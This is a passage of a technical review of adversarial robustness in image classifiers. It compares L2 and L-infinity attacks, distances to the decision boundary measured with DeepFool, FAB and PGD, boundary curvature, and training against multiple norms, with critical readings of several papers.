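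The study used both L2 and L-infinity PGD but did not compare how much each benefits from interference. The formula allows a comparison in a simple case, where the directions of seven classes are evenly spaced around a circle in a two-dimensional layer. In this case, the L2 attack moves the representation as far as any perturbation of its length can. The L-infinity attack keeps only the signs of the dot products and, at equal length, moves the representation about 96% as far. If the directions are unevenly spaced, the perturbation that raises the loss most may not be the one that moves the representation furthest, so an L-infinity attack could move it further than an L2 attack.

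Stevinson and colleagues then trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, froze it, and inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores. Two of their attack budgets allow perturbations of similar maximum Euclidean length, since an L-infinity budget of 0.01 limits the length to 0.55. The table gives robust accuracy at those two budgets as a share of clean accuracy, averaged over five training runs.

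| Width of the narrow layer | L-infinity PGD, 0.01 | L2 PGD, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.7% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 69.6% | 60.8% |
| 5 | 77.0% | 69.2% |
| 10 | 81.8% | 72.6% |

Robust accuracy falls under both norms as the layer narrows. As the explanation from length alone would predict, the L2 attack does more damage at every width, even though its budget is slightly shorter. The gap shrinks from nine points at width 10 to three at width 2, as expected if superposition favoured L-infinity attacks. But results at width 2 varied by about four or five points between training runs, so the shrinking gap is weak evidence.

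At larger budgets, the L-infinity attack appears far stronger. With a budget of 0.05, which allows an L2 length of up to 2.8, it left only 5% to 11% of clean accuracy, while the L2 attack with a budget of 5 left 30% to 43%. The step size probably explains this difference. Both attacks took 100 steps of 0.01, which in L2 can move a perturbation at most 1 from its starting point, so the L2 attack could not make full use of its budget. A single L-infinity step of 0.01 can cover an L2 length of 0.55.

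The link between superposition and robustness on real images is also less clear than the table suggests. In a later version of the study, Stevinson and colleagues trained a larger transformer together with its narrow layer and attacked it with L-infinity PGD at 2/255. Narrowing the layer from ten dimensions to two lowered clean accuracy from 89.1% to 57.6%, but lowered accuracy under attack only from 13.8% to 11.5%. Accuracy under attack therefore rose from 15% to 20% of clean accuracy, the opposite of the earlier trend.

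Superposition isn't necessary for an attack to work. Stevinson and colleagues also attacked a network that does modular addition. It represents the relevant features in perpendicular directions, but PGD could still change one of its answers with a perturbation of L2 length 0.17. To do the same by changing a single input number took a length of 0.97, and a uniform perturbation took 6.20. Spreading a perturbation out therefore does little harm unless it also follows the pattern the network is sensitive to.

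### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment could test these explanations against one another on the same networks.

1. Train ordinary, L2-trained and L-infinity-trained networks, with several widths for the last layer before the scores and several training runs of each.
2. Attack each image with L-infinity PGD and L2 PGD at the same applied length, matching in both directions as described earlier. Use enough steps and restarts that further searching no longer helps either attack.
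3. As a control, shuffle the signs of each L-infinity perturbation at random. The result is just as long and just as evenly spread, but no longer follows the gradient.
4. Measure how far each perturbation moves the representation, and separate the part of the move that changes the differences between class scores from the part that doesn't.
5. Count how many of a robust network's features it takes to reconstruct each perturbation.

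If the L-infinity perturbations move the representation no further than the L2 ones, length is enough to explain the gap at the customary budgets. Weak features could still explain why such small changes to each pixel can fool a network. One could test this by training networks on artificial data with increasing numbers of weak features while holding clean accuracy constant. The L-infinity budget needed to fool the network should shrink as weak features are added, while the L2 budget should stay about the same.

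If the L-infinity perturbations do move the representation further, the control shows whether spreading the perturbation evenly is enough to cause this. Dense mixtures would be the likely cause if the L-infinity perturbations also contain more features than the L2 ones and their larger effect disappears after adversarial training. If superposition is the cause, the difference in effect should grow as the layer narrows, even in ordinary networks. If the difference appears only at large budgets and fades as both perturbations get shorter, curvature is the more likely cause.

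## How far are images from the decision boundary in each norm?

If the decision boundary is flat, an image's distance to it in either norm can be calculated from the classifier's weights. Real boundaries are curved, so researchers have to search for the nearest point and may not find it.

### Flat boundaries

Suppose a linear classifier chooses between two classes. Let F(x) = w · x + b be the score of the correct class minus the score of the other, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The value of F at the image is the margin, m, which is positive if the classifier is right. A perturbation δ reaches the boundary when w · δ = −m. A perturbation of norm r can change w · δ by at most r times the dual norm of w, so the distances are

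L2 distance = m / ‖w‖₂

L-infinity distance = m / ‖w‖₁.

For example, let w = (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and m = 0.18. Then ‖w‖₂ is 1 and ‖w‖₁ is 1.8, so the L2 distance is 0.18 and the L-infinity distance is 0.1. The smallest perturbation in L2 is (−0.144, −0.072, −0.072, −0.036), while the smallest in L-infinity lowers all four numbers by 0.1. Both reduce F by 0.18. The L-infinity solution has a Euclidean length of 0.2, 11% more than the minimum of 0.18, and the L2 solution has a largest change of 0.144, 44% more than the minimum of 0.1.

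Dividing the L2 distance by the L-infinity distance cancels the margin and leaves ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. This ratio is 1 if only one weight is nonzero and √d if all the weights have the same magnitude. For independent Gaussian weights with mean zero, it is about √(2d/π), or 44 for CIFAR-10.

Because the ratio depends on the weights, the two norms can rank classifiers differently. A second classifier with w = (1, 0, 0, 0) and a margin of 0.15 has a boundary distance of 0.15 in both norms. Its boundary is closer than the first classifier's in L2 but further away in L-infinity.

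### Random boundaries in high dimensions

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, use the near-constancy of this ratio to save computing time when estimating the surface area of a network's decision boundary. They expect this area to be smaller in networks that classify new images well. A formula Weyl published in 1939 implies that the points within a small distance ε of a surface fill a volume of about 2ε times the surface's area. They therefore pick random points and count how many lie within ε of the boundary.

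Weyl's formula requires Euclidean distance, but Burfitt and colleagues test each point with FGSM, which is fast and measures distance in L-infinity. To justify this, they prove that in high dimensions, the ratio of the L2 distance to the L-infinity distance between a fixed point and a randomly oriented hyperplane is almost the same for nearly every orientation.

The paper's printed formula for the average ratio of L2 to L-infinity distance in n dimensions approaches √(2/π), or 0.80. This can't be right, because an L2 distance is never smaller than the corresponding L-infinity distance. The proof uses 1 as the L-infinity norm of the point (1, …, 1)/√n, but the correct value is 1/√n. Restoring the missing factor of √n gives an average ratio of about √(2n/π). This matches the result for Gaussian weights, as expected, because a vector of independent Gaussian draws points in a uniformly random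 direction.

The same correction applies to their bound on the spread. For n = 3,000, they calculate a probability of at most 0.152 that the ratio differs from its average by 0.05 or more. After the correction, the average is 43.7 and the tolerance is 2.7, so the ratio lies between about 41 and 46 with probability at least 85%. The bound is very loose. In a simulation with 10,000 samples, Burfitt and colleagues found that deviations this large practically never occur, and a direct calculation gives a standard deviation of only about 0.2.

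If the ratio is nearly constant, the points within a given L-infinity distance of the boundary are roughly the points within some larger L2 distance. Burfitt and colleagues only need areas up to a common factor, so neither the choice of norm nor the missing √n invalidates the method. But the missing factor matters when judging whether the neighbourhood is small enough for Weyl's formula to simplify to 2ε times the area. That simplification requires a small Euclidean radius, and an L-infinity radius of 0.01 corresponds to a Euclidean radius of about 0.44.

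### Uneven gradients and curved boundaries

The theorem assumes that the hyperplane's direction is random, but training gives a network's gradients a pattern. If the gradient is stronger on the object than in the background, as in the earlier example, the ratio on CIFAR-10 falls from 44 to about 38. It would fall to 1 if the network relied on a single input value. The ratio can also differ between networks. If one network's gradients are more even than another's, comparing them with an L-infinity attack does not separate that difference from a difference in Euclidean distance.

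The theorem also assumes a flat boundary. Let a and b be the changes to two numbers in an image, and suppose the score difference is F = 1 − a − b². At the image, the gradient is (−1, 0), so a flat approximation puts the boundary at a = 1, a distance of 1 in both norms. The true boundary, a = 1 − b², curves towards the image on either side. Its nearest point in L2 is about (0.5, 0.71), at a distance of 0.87, and its nearest point in L-infinity is about (0.62, 0.62), at a distance of 0.62. The flat approximation therefore overstates both distances, and it gives a ratio of L2 to L-infinity distance of 1 when the true ratio is about 1.4.

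Burfitt and colleagues defend assuming that the boundary is flat by citing earlier evidence that boundaries near attacked images are flat in almost all directions. This may be enough for an approximate conversion, but attacks search for the few directions in which the boundary is not flat.

### DeepFool

Computing the exact distance from an image to a deep network's decision boundary is computationally infeasible except for small or specially structured networks. Researchers therefore use minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced an early and very fast one, DeepFool, in 2016.

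1. Calculate the class scores and their gradients at the current point, starting from the image.
2. For each wrong class l, treat the difference between its score and that of the correct class c as linear. The boundary between them is then a hyperplane at a distance of |f_l − f_c| / ‖∇f_l − ∇f_c‖, where the norm of the gradient is the dual of the norm chosen for the distance.
3. Move to the closest point on the nearest hyperplane, going slightly past it, and cut pixel values back to the valid range.
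4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, return to step 1 from the new point.

Step 2 applies the formula for a flat boundary again at each new point. *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks* (Moosavi Dezfooli, 2019) presents DeepFool as an efficient and accurate way to find minimal perturbations, and extends it to other norms. In one example, DeepFool and FGSM both make a network classify a whale as a turtle, but DeepFool's perturbation is smaller.

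DeepFool can overestimate the distance because it stops at the first boundary point it crosses, even if another is closer. In the two-number example, it would move straight to (1, 0), overstating the L2 distance by 15% and the L-infinity distance by 62%.

### FAB

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* introduces FAB, which treats the decision boundary as locally flat, as DeepFool does, but keeps searching after the label changes. FAB follows the same steps in each norm.

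1. At the current point, find the nearest approximate hyperplane, as DeepFool does.
2. Find the closest valid image on that hyperplane to the current point, and the closest to the original image. Both searches respect the pixel limits exactly, whereas DeepFool ignores the limits and clips afterwards.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two, overshooting slightly. The share given to the original image's projection pulls the search back towards the original.
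4. If the label has changed, record the perturbation if it is the smallest so far. Then shrink the current perturbation by 10% and continue from there.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, usually 100, search along the line between the original image and the best attacked image for a point closer to the boundary.

The whole procedure can also restart from random points near the image. In the two-number example, a search that starts at the image would stay on the line b = 0 and miss the closer points on either side, which a random start off that line could find.

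FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying all the class scores by a constant doesn't change its result. Rescaling the scores can change the result of PGD on the usual loss, although it doesn't move the boundary. On one defended CIFAR-10 network with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, PGD left accuracy at 90.2%. After the experimenters divided the scores by a million, PGD lowered it to 12.9%, or 2.5% with a larger step. FAB lowered accuracy to 0.3% on the original network, so the boundary was close to the images, but PGD had failed to find it.

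### Distances in both norms

The FAB experiments measured average distances in both norms for the same networks, so we can use them as a rough test of the predicted ratio. The averages include only correctly classified images on which the attack succeeded.

| Images and network | L2 distance | L-infinity distance | Ratio | Ratio for Gaussian weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.21 | 0.006 | 35 | 44 |
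| CIFAR-10, L2-trained | 0.70 | 0.019 | 37 | 44 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity-trained | 0.73 | 0.024 | 30 | 44 |
| Digits, ordinary | 1.00 | 0.066 | 15 | 22 |
| Digits, L2-trained | 2.24 | 0.170 | 13 | 22 |
| Digits, L-infinity-trained | 1.12 | 0.326 | 3.4 | 22 |

On CIFAR-10, the ratios are somewhat below the prediction, as expected from uneven gradients. They are approximate, because rounding alone means the ordinary network's ratio could be anywhere from about 32 to 39. On a subset of ImageNet, an L2 budget of 0.4 and an L-infinity budget of 0.5/255 both reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to roughly 40%. This implies a ratio of about 200, compared with a prediction of 310 for images of 224 by 224 pixels.

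The prediction fails badly on the L-infinity-trained digit network, where the ratio is 3.4 instead of 22. The network's average L-infinity distance is 0.326, so a successful perturbation typically has to change at least one pixel by about that much. An L2 length of 1.12 is enough to change only about 12 of the 784 pixels by 0.326, so the successful L2 perturbations must concentrate on a few pixels. Multiplying this network's L-infinity distance by 22 would give an L2 estimate of 7.2, more than six times the actual distance.

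Relative to the average distance to the boundary, the customary CIFAR-10 budget is about twice as large for L-infinity attacks as for L2 attacks on all three networks. On the ordinary network, the L2 budget of 0.5 is 2.4 times the average L2 distance, while the L-infinity budget of 8/255 is 5.2 times the average L-infinity distance. On both adversarially trained networks, the L2 budget is about 0.7 times the average L2 distance, and the L-infinity budget is between 1.3 and 1.7 times the average L-infinity distance. Raising the L2 budget to about 1 would make the two budgets roughly equal relative to these distances.

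### Why measured distances are upper bounds

A measured distance is an upper bound on the true distance, because the attack may have missed a closer boundary point. The size of any overestimate depends on the attack.

The L-infinity-trained digit network is an extreme case of distance estimates varying with the attack. Its average L2 distance is 4.95 under DeepFool, 1.76 under Carlini and Wagner's attack, and 1.12 under FAB. At an L2 budget of 2, the network is 57.8% accurate against PGD with 100 restarts but only 0.2% accurate against FAB with the same number. The ratio of L2 to L-infinity distance also depends on the attack, at 9.7 for DeepFool and 3.4 for FAB.

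Running several attacks and keeping the smallest successful perturbation for each image tightens the bound. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) choose such combinations automatically. They count each forward or backward pass through the network as a query. Starting with no attacks, their procedure repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack most improves the results per extra query. They built the combinations on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images per network and norm. The smallest distances also give the network's accuracy under these attacks at every perturbation budget, because an image withstands the attacks if its measured distance is larger than the budget.

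Scionis and colleagues compared their combinations with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes FAB. With 12,000 queries per image, the L2 combination was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 test networks at the usual budgets, and lowered accuracy by a further 1.5 percentage points on average. On one ImageNet network, accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination. In L-infinity, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average.

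Standard attacks therefore seem to overestimate L2 distances more than L-infinity distances on these networks, which makes L2 attacks look weaker than they are. Twelve of the 13 networks were L-infinity-trained. The two methods' accuracies under L2 attack differed by at most 0.1 points on the four L2-trained networks among the 17 used to build the combinations. So the overestimate may be largest when the attack and the training use different norms, which is a concern for any comparison of boundary distances between L2-trained and L-infinity-trained models.

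Scionis and colleagues also suggest a way to save queries when comparing two defences. If a new defence looks weaker after 4,000 queries than an established one does after 12,000, they reject the new one, because further queries can only make it look worse. The rule is reasonable in practice, but it doesn't prove the new defence is weaker, since a better attack might also lower the established defence's score. Their attacks all rely on gradients, so they may miss nearby boundary points in networks that hide or distort their gradients.

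### Fifty directions around each image

An image might be close to the decision boundary in only a few directions and much further from it in all others. Paiton and colleagues tested this on 100 CIFAR-10 images, ten from each class, using an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. Both networks classified all 100 images correctly.

For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation in L2 that changed the label, then the shortest one perpendicular to the first, then the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on. They found 50 such directions for every image and stopped there.

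They give the adversarial training budget as 0.5 without naming the norm. The norm is almost certainly L2, because an L-infinity budget of 0.5 would let the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The experiment therefore measures L2 distances before and after L2 training, so it can't directly test the claim by Garaev and colleagues that L-infinity training brings the boundary closer.

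An appendix lists accuracies at several perturbation lengths. These match each network's clean accuracy multiplied by the share of the 100 images that keep their label, so dividing by clean accuracy gives that share.

| L2 length | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
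| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

For the ordinary network, interpolating between the rows gives a median distance of about 0.11 in the first direction and 0.17 in the tenth. For the adversarially trained network, the medians are about 0.84 and 1.5. In both networks, the boundary is less than twice as far away in the tenth direction as in the first, and adversarial training multiplies the shortest distance by seven or eight. Paiton and colleagues' data and main text show that the distances increase after adversarial training, although their abstract refers to distances and curvatures that "reduce".

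A linear classifier could not produce this pattern. With ten classes, nine hyperplanes separate the correct class from the others. Without pixel limits, the search would find at most nine directions, because every remaining direction would be parallel to all nine hyperplanes. The boundary therefore has to bend to be so close in 50 perpendicular directions.

Paiton and colleagues also drew 100 random combinations of these directions and used a binary search to find the boundary along each. The typical distance to the boundary rose smoothly as they included more of the 50 directions, with most of the increase in the first few. The distance varied less in the adversarially trained network. They conclude that images have large, continuous regions of nearby boundary around them, contrary to earlier suggestions that successful perturbations are isolated or come from sharp spikes in the boundary.

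However, the averages for the random combinations are probably too low, because Paiton and colleagues left out combinations for which the boundary lay outside the valid pixel range. These could be up to 60% of the combinations for the ordinary network and 40% for the adversarially trained one, and they are presumably often the ones with the furthest boundary. The distances in the table don't have this problem, because the search for the 50 directions required valid images.

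The main results also held for a larger network, a WideResNet-70-16. When both networks were adversarially trained, its distances to the decision boundary were longer than the ResNet-50's, but architecture mattered much less than adversarial training. Distances were also longer on handwritten digits. The search was harder there, finding fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images, probably because their pixels are already close to pure black or white.

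Adversarial training also changed which classes lay nearby. Nearby labels became more varied for eight of the ten classes on the ResNet-50, but for only six on the WideResNet.

### Boundary curvature

The curvature of a boundary at a point, in a given direction, is one divided by the radius of the best-fitting circle, so a flat boundary has zero curvature. Paiton and colleagues count curvature as positive where the boundary bends towards the image and negative where it bends away. If the curvature is positive at the boundary point nearest the image, the circle's radius must be at least the distance from that point to the image. In the two-number example, the radius at (1, 0) is 0.5 and the distance is 1, so (1, 0) can't be the nearest point.

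Many networks use the ReLU activation function, so their decision boundaries consist of flat pieces joined at creases, and standard curvature formulas don't apply. Paiton and colleagues therefore used versions of their networks with a smooth activation function and measured curvature at boundary points around 50 images, using ten directions per image.

Every boundary point had positive curvature in some directions and negative curvature in others. For the ordinary network, the average curvature tended to be negative, so the boundary bent away from the image on balance. Curvature was much larger in the directions an attack found than in random ones. It was also larger at these nearby boundary points than at boundary points between two test images. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, especially in the directions the attack found.

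These results partly support the assumption of Burfitt and colleagues, since a boundary can be nearly flat in most of 3,072 directions and still bend sharply in the few dozen that matter to an attacker. The earlier evidence for flatness is less certain than it seemed. It comes from a group that included Moosavi Dezfooli, and Paiton and colleagues found that a curvature formula in his thesis was off by about 150 on average for a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 1, where every curvature should be 1. They acknowledge that the earlier measurements may still have been correct for the cases studied.

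Flattening the decision boundary seems to be one way to make a network robust, not just a side effect of adversarial training. Moosavi Dezfooli trained networks to minimise curvature directly instead of training them on attacked images, and reports robustness on par with adversarial training.

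## How does the norm used in training change the decision boundary?

Adversarial training is meant to keep the decision boundary out of a region around each training image. This region is a ball in L2 training and a cube in L-infinity training, so the two methods tend to produce different boundaries. Garaev and colleagues claim that L-infinity training also brings the boundary closer to the images, but the difference in shape alone does not show whether this is true.

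### Two concentric spheres

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, give an example in which one can calculate the best boundary for each norm. In d-dimensional space, one class lies on a sphere of radius r₁ and the other on a larger sphere of radius r₂ with the same centre. The best boundary for each norm consists of the points equally far from both spheres in that norm.

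In L2, this boundary is a third sphere halfway between the two. In L-infinity it has a different shape, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell find one of its points as follows.

1. Start at the north pole of the inner sphere, (0, …, 0, r₁), and rest a small cube on it, so that the centre of one face touches the pole.
2. Enlarge the cube, keeping it in contact with the pole, until its far corners reach the outer sphere. If the cube's sides have length 2Δ, its centre is (0, …, 0, r₁ + Δ) and one far corner is (Δ, …, Δ, r₁ + 2Δ).
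3. The centre is now at an L-infinity distance of Δ from both spheres, so it lies on the L-infinity-optimal boundary.
4. The corner lies on the outer sphere, so (d − 1)Δ² + (r₁ + 2Δ)² = r₂². Solving for Δ gives

Δ = (−2r₁ + √(r₁² + 3r₂² + d(r₂² − r₁²))) / (d + 3).

The cube's centre is directly above the pole, so Δ is also the centre's L2 distance from the inner sphere. A high-dimensional cube's corners are far from its centre, so they reach the outer sphere while the cube is still small, and Δ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√d as the dimension d grows.

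For radii of 1 and 1.3, the L2 distances from the pole are as follows.

| Dimensions | To the L2-optimal boundary | To the L-infinity-optimal boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.146 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.082 |
| 500 | 0.15 | 0.033 |
| 3,072 | 0.15 | 0.014 |

In 500 dimensions, an L2 attacker who starts at the pole of a sphere needs a perturbation only about a fifth as long to cross the L-infinity-optimal boundary as to cross the L2-optimal one. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also trained classifiers on such spheres with a loss designed for L-infinity robustness, and the classifiers became less robust to L2 attacks as the dimension rose.

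Schott and colleagues reported that a handwritten-digit network trained against L-infinity attacks was only 35% accurate under L2 attacks, and described it as overfitting to L-infinity. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use the theorem to argue that the network did what it was trained to do, since a boundary that is robust in L-infinity can be a poor one in L2. They add that Schott and colleagues' own models show a similar trade-off. One was 80% accurate under L2 attacks and 8% under L-infinity attacks, while the other was 39% accurate under L2 attacks and 77% under L-infinity attacks.

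The theorem supports the claim of Garaev and colleagues less strongly than it may appear to, because it concerns the shortest distance to the boundary, while they measured average distances. At the pole, all but one of the coordinates are zero, whereas at a random point on the inner sphere they are all small and of broadly similar size. For d = 500, a rough calculation that treats these coordinates as Gaussian puts the L-infinity-optimal boundary at an L2 distance of about 0.145 from such a point, almost as far as the L2-optimal boundary.

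Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also conclude that, in general, no single boundary can be optimally robust in every norm, but their example doesn't prove this. They measure a boundary's robustness by its smallest distance from any data point. In L-infinity, the two spheres are closest where all the coordinates have the same magnitude, and the gap there is 0.3/√500, or 0.0134. No boundary can stay more than half that distance, 0.0067, from both classes. The halfway sphere achieves this, because each of its points is at least 0.15 from the data in L2, and so at least 0.15/√500 in L-infinity. By their measure, the halfway sphere is therefore optimal in both norms. L-infinity training might still find a boundary that is worse in L2, but in this example it doesn't have to.

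### The distances that Garaev and colleagues measured

Garaev and colleagues used DeepFool, which searches for minimal perturbations, to estimate the mean L2 distance from CIFAR-10 images to the decision boundary.

| Training | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.179 | 0.17 |
| L2 | 0.659 | 1.37 |
| L-infinity | 0.102 | 1.18 |

L-infinity training reduced the mean distance to the decision boundary by 43% on the ResNet-18 but multiplied it by about seven on the ResNet-50, so the claim that it brings the boundary closer holds for only the first of these networks. L2 training put the boundary further away than L-infinity training did on both networks, which is unsurprising when the distance is measured in L2.

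The ResNet-50s were trained with 20 PGD steps per attack, while Garaev and colleagues trained the ResNet-18s themselves with only five to save computation. The difference between the columns could therefore come from the training procedure rather than the architecture.

The FAB experiments described earlier agree with the ResNet-50 results. The L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network had a mean L2 distance of 0.73, compared with 0.21 for the ordinary network, and its L-infinity distance was about four times the ordinary network's.

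Robust accuracy provides another check on boundary distance, because an image that withstands all L2 perturbations up to 0.5 is at least 0.5 from the boundary. Maini and colleagues trained a variant of ResNet-18 against L-infinity attacks with a budget of 0.03, and it was 57.3% accurate under a large set of L2 attacks at 0.5. Unless those attacks missed many perturbations that would have succeeded, the network's mean L2 distance to the boundary is at least 0.573 × 0.5, or about 0.29. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang et al., 2026) reports 58.2% for the same kind of network and almost the same training budget. So L-infinity training doesn't generally leave a ResNet-18 with a boundary only 0.102 away.

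Garaev and colleagues write in their conclusion that L-infinity training reduces the distance between the boundary and the network's representations. But DeepFool perturbs images, and the distances in the table are lengths in the space of images. The distance from a representation is a different quantity. At the last layer, where the class scores are linear, the distance from a representation to the boundary between classes i and j is

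|fᵢ − fⱼ| / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₂,

where wᵢ is the list of weights that produces the score fᵢ. Training could increase this distance and still bring the boundary closer to the image, if it also made the representation move further for a given change in the image. Garaev and colleagues did not measure either effect.

### Can the ResNet-18 figure be right?

Garaev and colleagues found the figure of 0.102 odd because it is smaller than the training budget, even though the network resists PGD to some extent. They question whether measuring distances this way is reliable, but their conclusion relies on the measurement.

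Comparing the mean L2 distance of 0.102 with the training budget does not give a good reason for doubt. The L-infinity ResNet-50 was trained with a budget of 0.03. If the same budget was used here, 0.102 is larger, and the two numbers are also in different norms. A network that withstands every L-infinity perturbation up to 0.03 has a guaranteed L2 distance to the decision boundary of only 0.03, because an L2 attacker may change a single input value by slightly more than that. A mean L2 distance of 0.102 is therefore compatible with perfect robustness at the L-infinity budget.

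However, the perturbations would have to be concentrated in a few numbers. To fool such a network, a perturbation has to change at least one number by more than 0.03, so an L2 norm of 0.102 would be at most 3.4 times its L-infinity norm. This is possible, since this ratio was between 1.6 and 7.3 for the successful L2 perturbations on the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50.

The network's accuracy under L2 attack is harder to reconcile with the distance. By Markov's inequality, the share of cases in which a nonnegative quantity reaches t is at most its mean divided by t. The mean distance is 0.102, so at most 0.102/0.25, or 41%, of the images can be 0.25 or more from the boundary. Yet Garaev and colleagues report that the same network is 55% accurate under an L2 PGD attack.

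The table that reports this accuracy doesn't give the attack's radius. If the radius was 0.25, which the paper calls a widely used value and uses in several other experiments, the accuracy and the distance can't both be right. They are compatible only if the radius was at most 0.102/0.55, or about 0.185. A poor DeepFool search wouldn't explain the conflict, because DeepFool's distances are upper bounds and the true mean could only be lower.

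A weak PGD attack is one possible explanation. If PGD missed perturbations that DeepFool found, the true accuracy would be lower than 55%. L2 attacks can overestimate the robustness of L-infinity-trained networks. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that an L-infinity-trained network for handwritten digits had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most pixels in those images are zero, so small changes to them had no effect and gave L2 attacks no gradient to follow. The network appeared robust to L2 PGD, but attacks that don't use gradients defeated it. Pixels in CIFAR-10 photographs are rarely zero, so this mechanism is less likely there.

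A difference in units could also explain the conflict. Many programs rescale images to a standard deviation of 1 before passing them to the network. The pixel values of CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so an attack with a radius of 0.25 on the rescaled images would have a radius of about 0.06 on the original scale. An accuracy of 55% would then require a mean distance of 0.034. The DeepFool distances seem to be on the original scale, because the value for the ordinary ResNet-18, 0.179, is close to the 0.21 measured with FAB on a similar network.

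The training budget may also have been small. The L-infinity-trained ResNet-18 was 94% accurate on clean images, only one point below the ordinary network. Maini and colleagues' corresponding network was 83.3% accurate, which is more typical of L-infinity training at the usual budget. A small budget would explain why the boundary hardly moved outwards, but not why it moved inwards. The inward movement might be due to chance differences between training runs, since Garaev and colleagues report only one distance for each kind of network.

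None of these explanations is certain, but the ResNet-18 result is too doubtful to outweigh the ResNet-50 result and the other measurements. L-infinity training probably increases the L2 distance between images and the boundary, though by less than L2 training with a large enough budget would.

### Why robustness in two norms can conflict

Even if L-infinity training improves robustness in L2, a network might not be able to maximize its robustness in both norms at once. Tramèr and Boneh prove that robustness in L-infinity and robustness in L1 can conflict. They use the weak-features model of Tsipras and colleagues, in which the strong feature equals the label y (+1 or −1) with probability p₀. The d weak features each have mean yη, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

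The L-infinity attacker has a budget of 2η, and the L1 attacker has a budget of 2. The proof can proceed as follows.

1. The L-infinity attacker takes an example of class +1 and lowers every weak feature by 2η. The weak features now have a mean of −η, as they would in class −1. The strong feature is still +1 with probability p₀.
2. The L1 attacker takes an example of class −1 and reverses its strong feature, which uses the whole budget of 2. The strong feature is now +1 with probability p₀, and the weak features still have a mean of −η.
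3. The two attacked examples have exactly the same distribution, but their correct labels differ. If a classifier labels a certain share of the first kind correctly, it labels the same share of the second kind incorrectly.
4. The same argument applies with the classes exchanged. The error rates under the two attacks therefore add up to at least 100%.

A classifier can either resist the L-infinity attack by relying on the strong feature or resist the L1 attack by relying on the weak features. No classifier can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks, and when the classes are equally common, a classifier that always answers +1 also has 50% error.

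Tramèr and Boneh cite Khoury and Hadfield-Menell for the conflict between L-infinity and L2. But the argument above also works for an L2 attacker with a budget of 2, because reversing the strong feature changes only one coordinate, and the change has the same size in L1 and L2.

Suppose α is 4 and there are 3,072 weak features. A classifier that sums the weak features is about 98% accurate under any L2 attack of length 2, but an L-infinity attack of size 0.144 defeats it. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is unaffected by the L-infinity attack but defeated by the L2 attack. The proof shows that no classifier does well against both.

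However, the L-infinity attack in this example has an L2 length of 8, four times the L2 budget. If the L2 budget were also 8, the L2 attacker could use every perturbation available to the L-infinity attacker, and no classifier could withstand the L2 attacker alone. The conflict between L-infinity and L2 in this model therefore depends on allowing the L-infinity attacker a larger L2 length, as the usual budgets do.

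Tramèr and Boneh also looked for the conflict between L-infinity and L1 in networks trained on CIFAR-10. They measured union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack in a set. An L-infinity-trained network was 71.0% accurate under L-infinity attacks at 4/255, and an L1-trained network was 66.2% accurate under L1 attacks at about 7.8. Without any conflict, a single network could match both figures and might have a union accuracy of up to 66.2%. Their best network trained against both attacks reached 61.1%. The five-point shortfall is consistent with a conflict, but better training might reduce it.

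### Training against several norms at once

Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of training against several attacks. For each image, the "max" strategy runs every attack and trains on whichever result has the highest loss, while the "avg" strategy trains on all of them. Both need a lot of compute, because the amount grows with the number of norms.

Maini and colleagues combine the norms within a single attack, which they call multi steepest descent (MSD).

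1. From the current perturbation, take one step of the best kind for each norm.
2. Project each result onto the region that its own norm allows.
3. Calculate the loss for each candidate and keep the one with the highest loss.
4. Repeat from the new perturbation, and train the network on the final one.

An attack can therefore switch norms as it proceeds, taking an L2 step from a point that an L-infinity step reached. The following accuracies are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

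| Training | Clean | L-infinity, 0.03 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Avg | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

The L-infinity-trained network is almost as accurate as the L2-trained one under the L2 attacks and much more accurate under the L-infinity attacks. This is expected given the budgets, which allow the L-infinity attacks to be more than three times as long. The L-infinity-trained network's main weakness is L1 attacks, which can change a few pixels a great deal.

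Training with MSD sacrifices little robustness by comparison. The MSD network is 2.7 points less accurate than the L-infinity-trained network under L-infinity attacks, and more accurate than the L2-trained network under L2 attacks. At these budgets, robustness to L-infinity attacks and robustness to L2 attacks seem compatible.

### Why L2 robustness can come without L2 training

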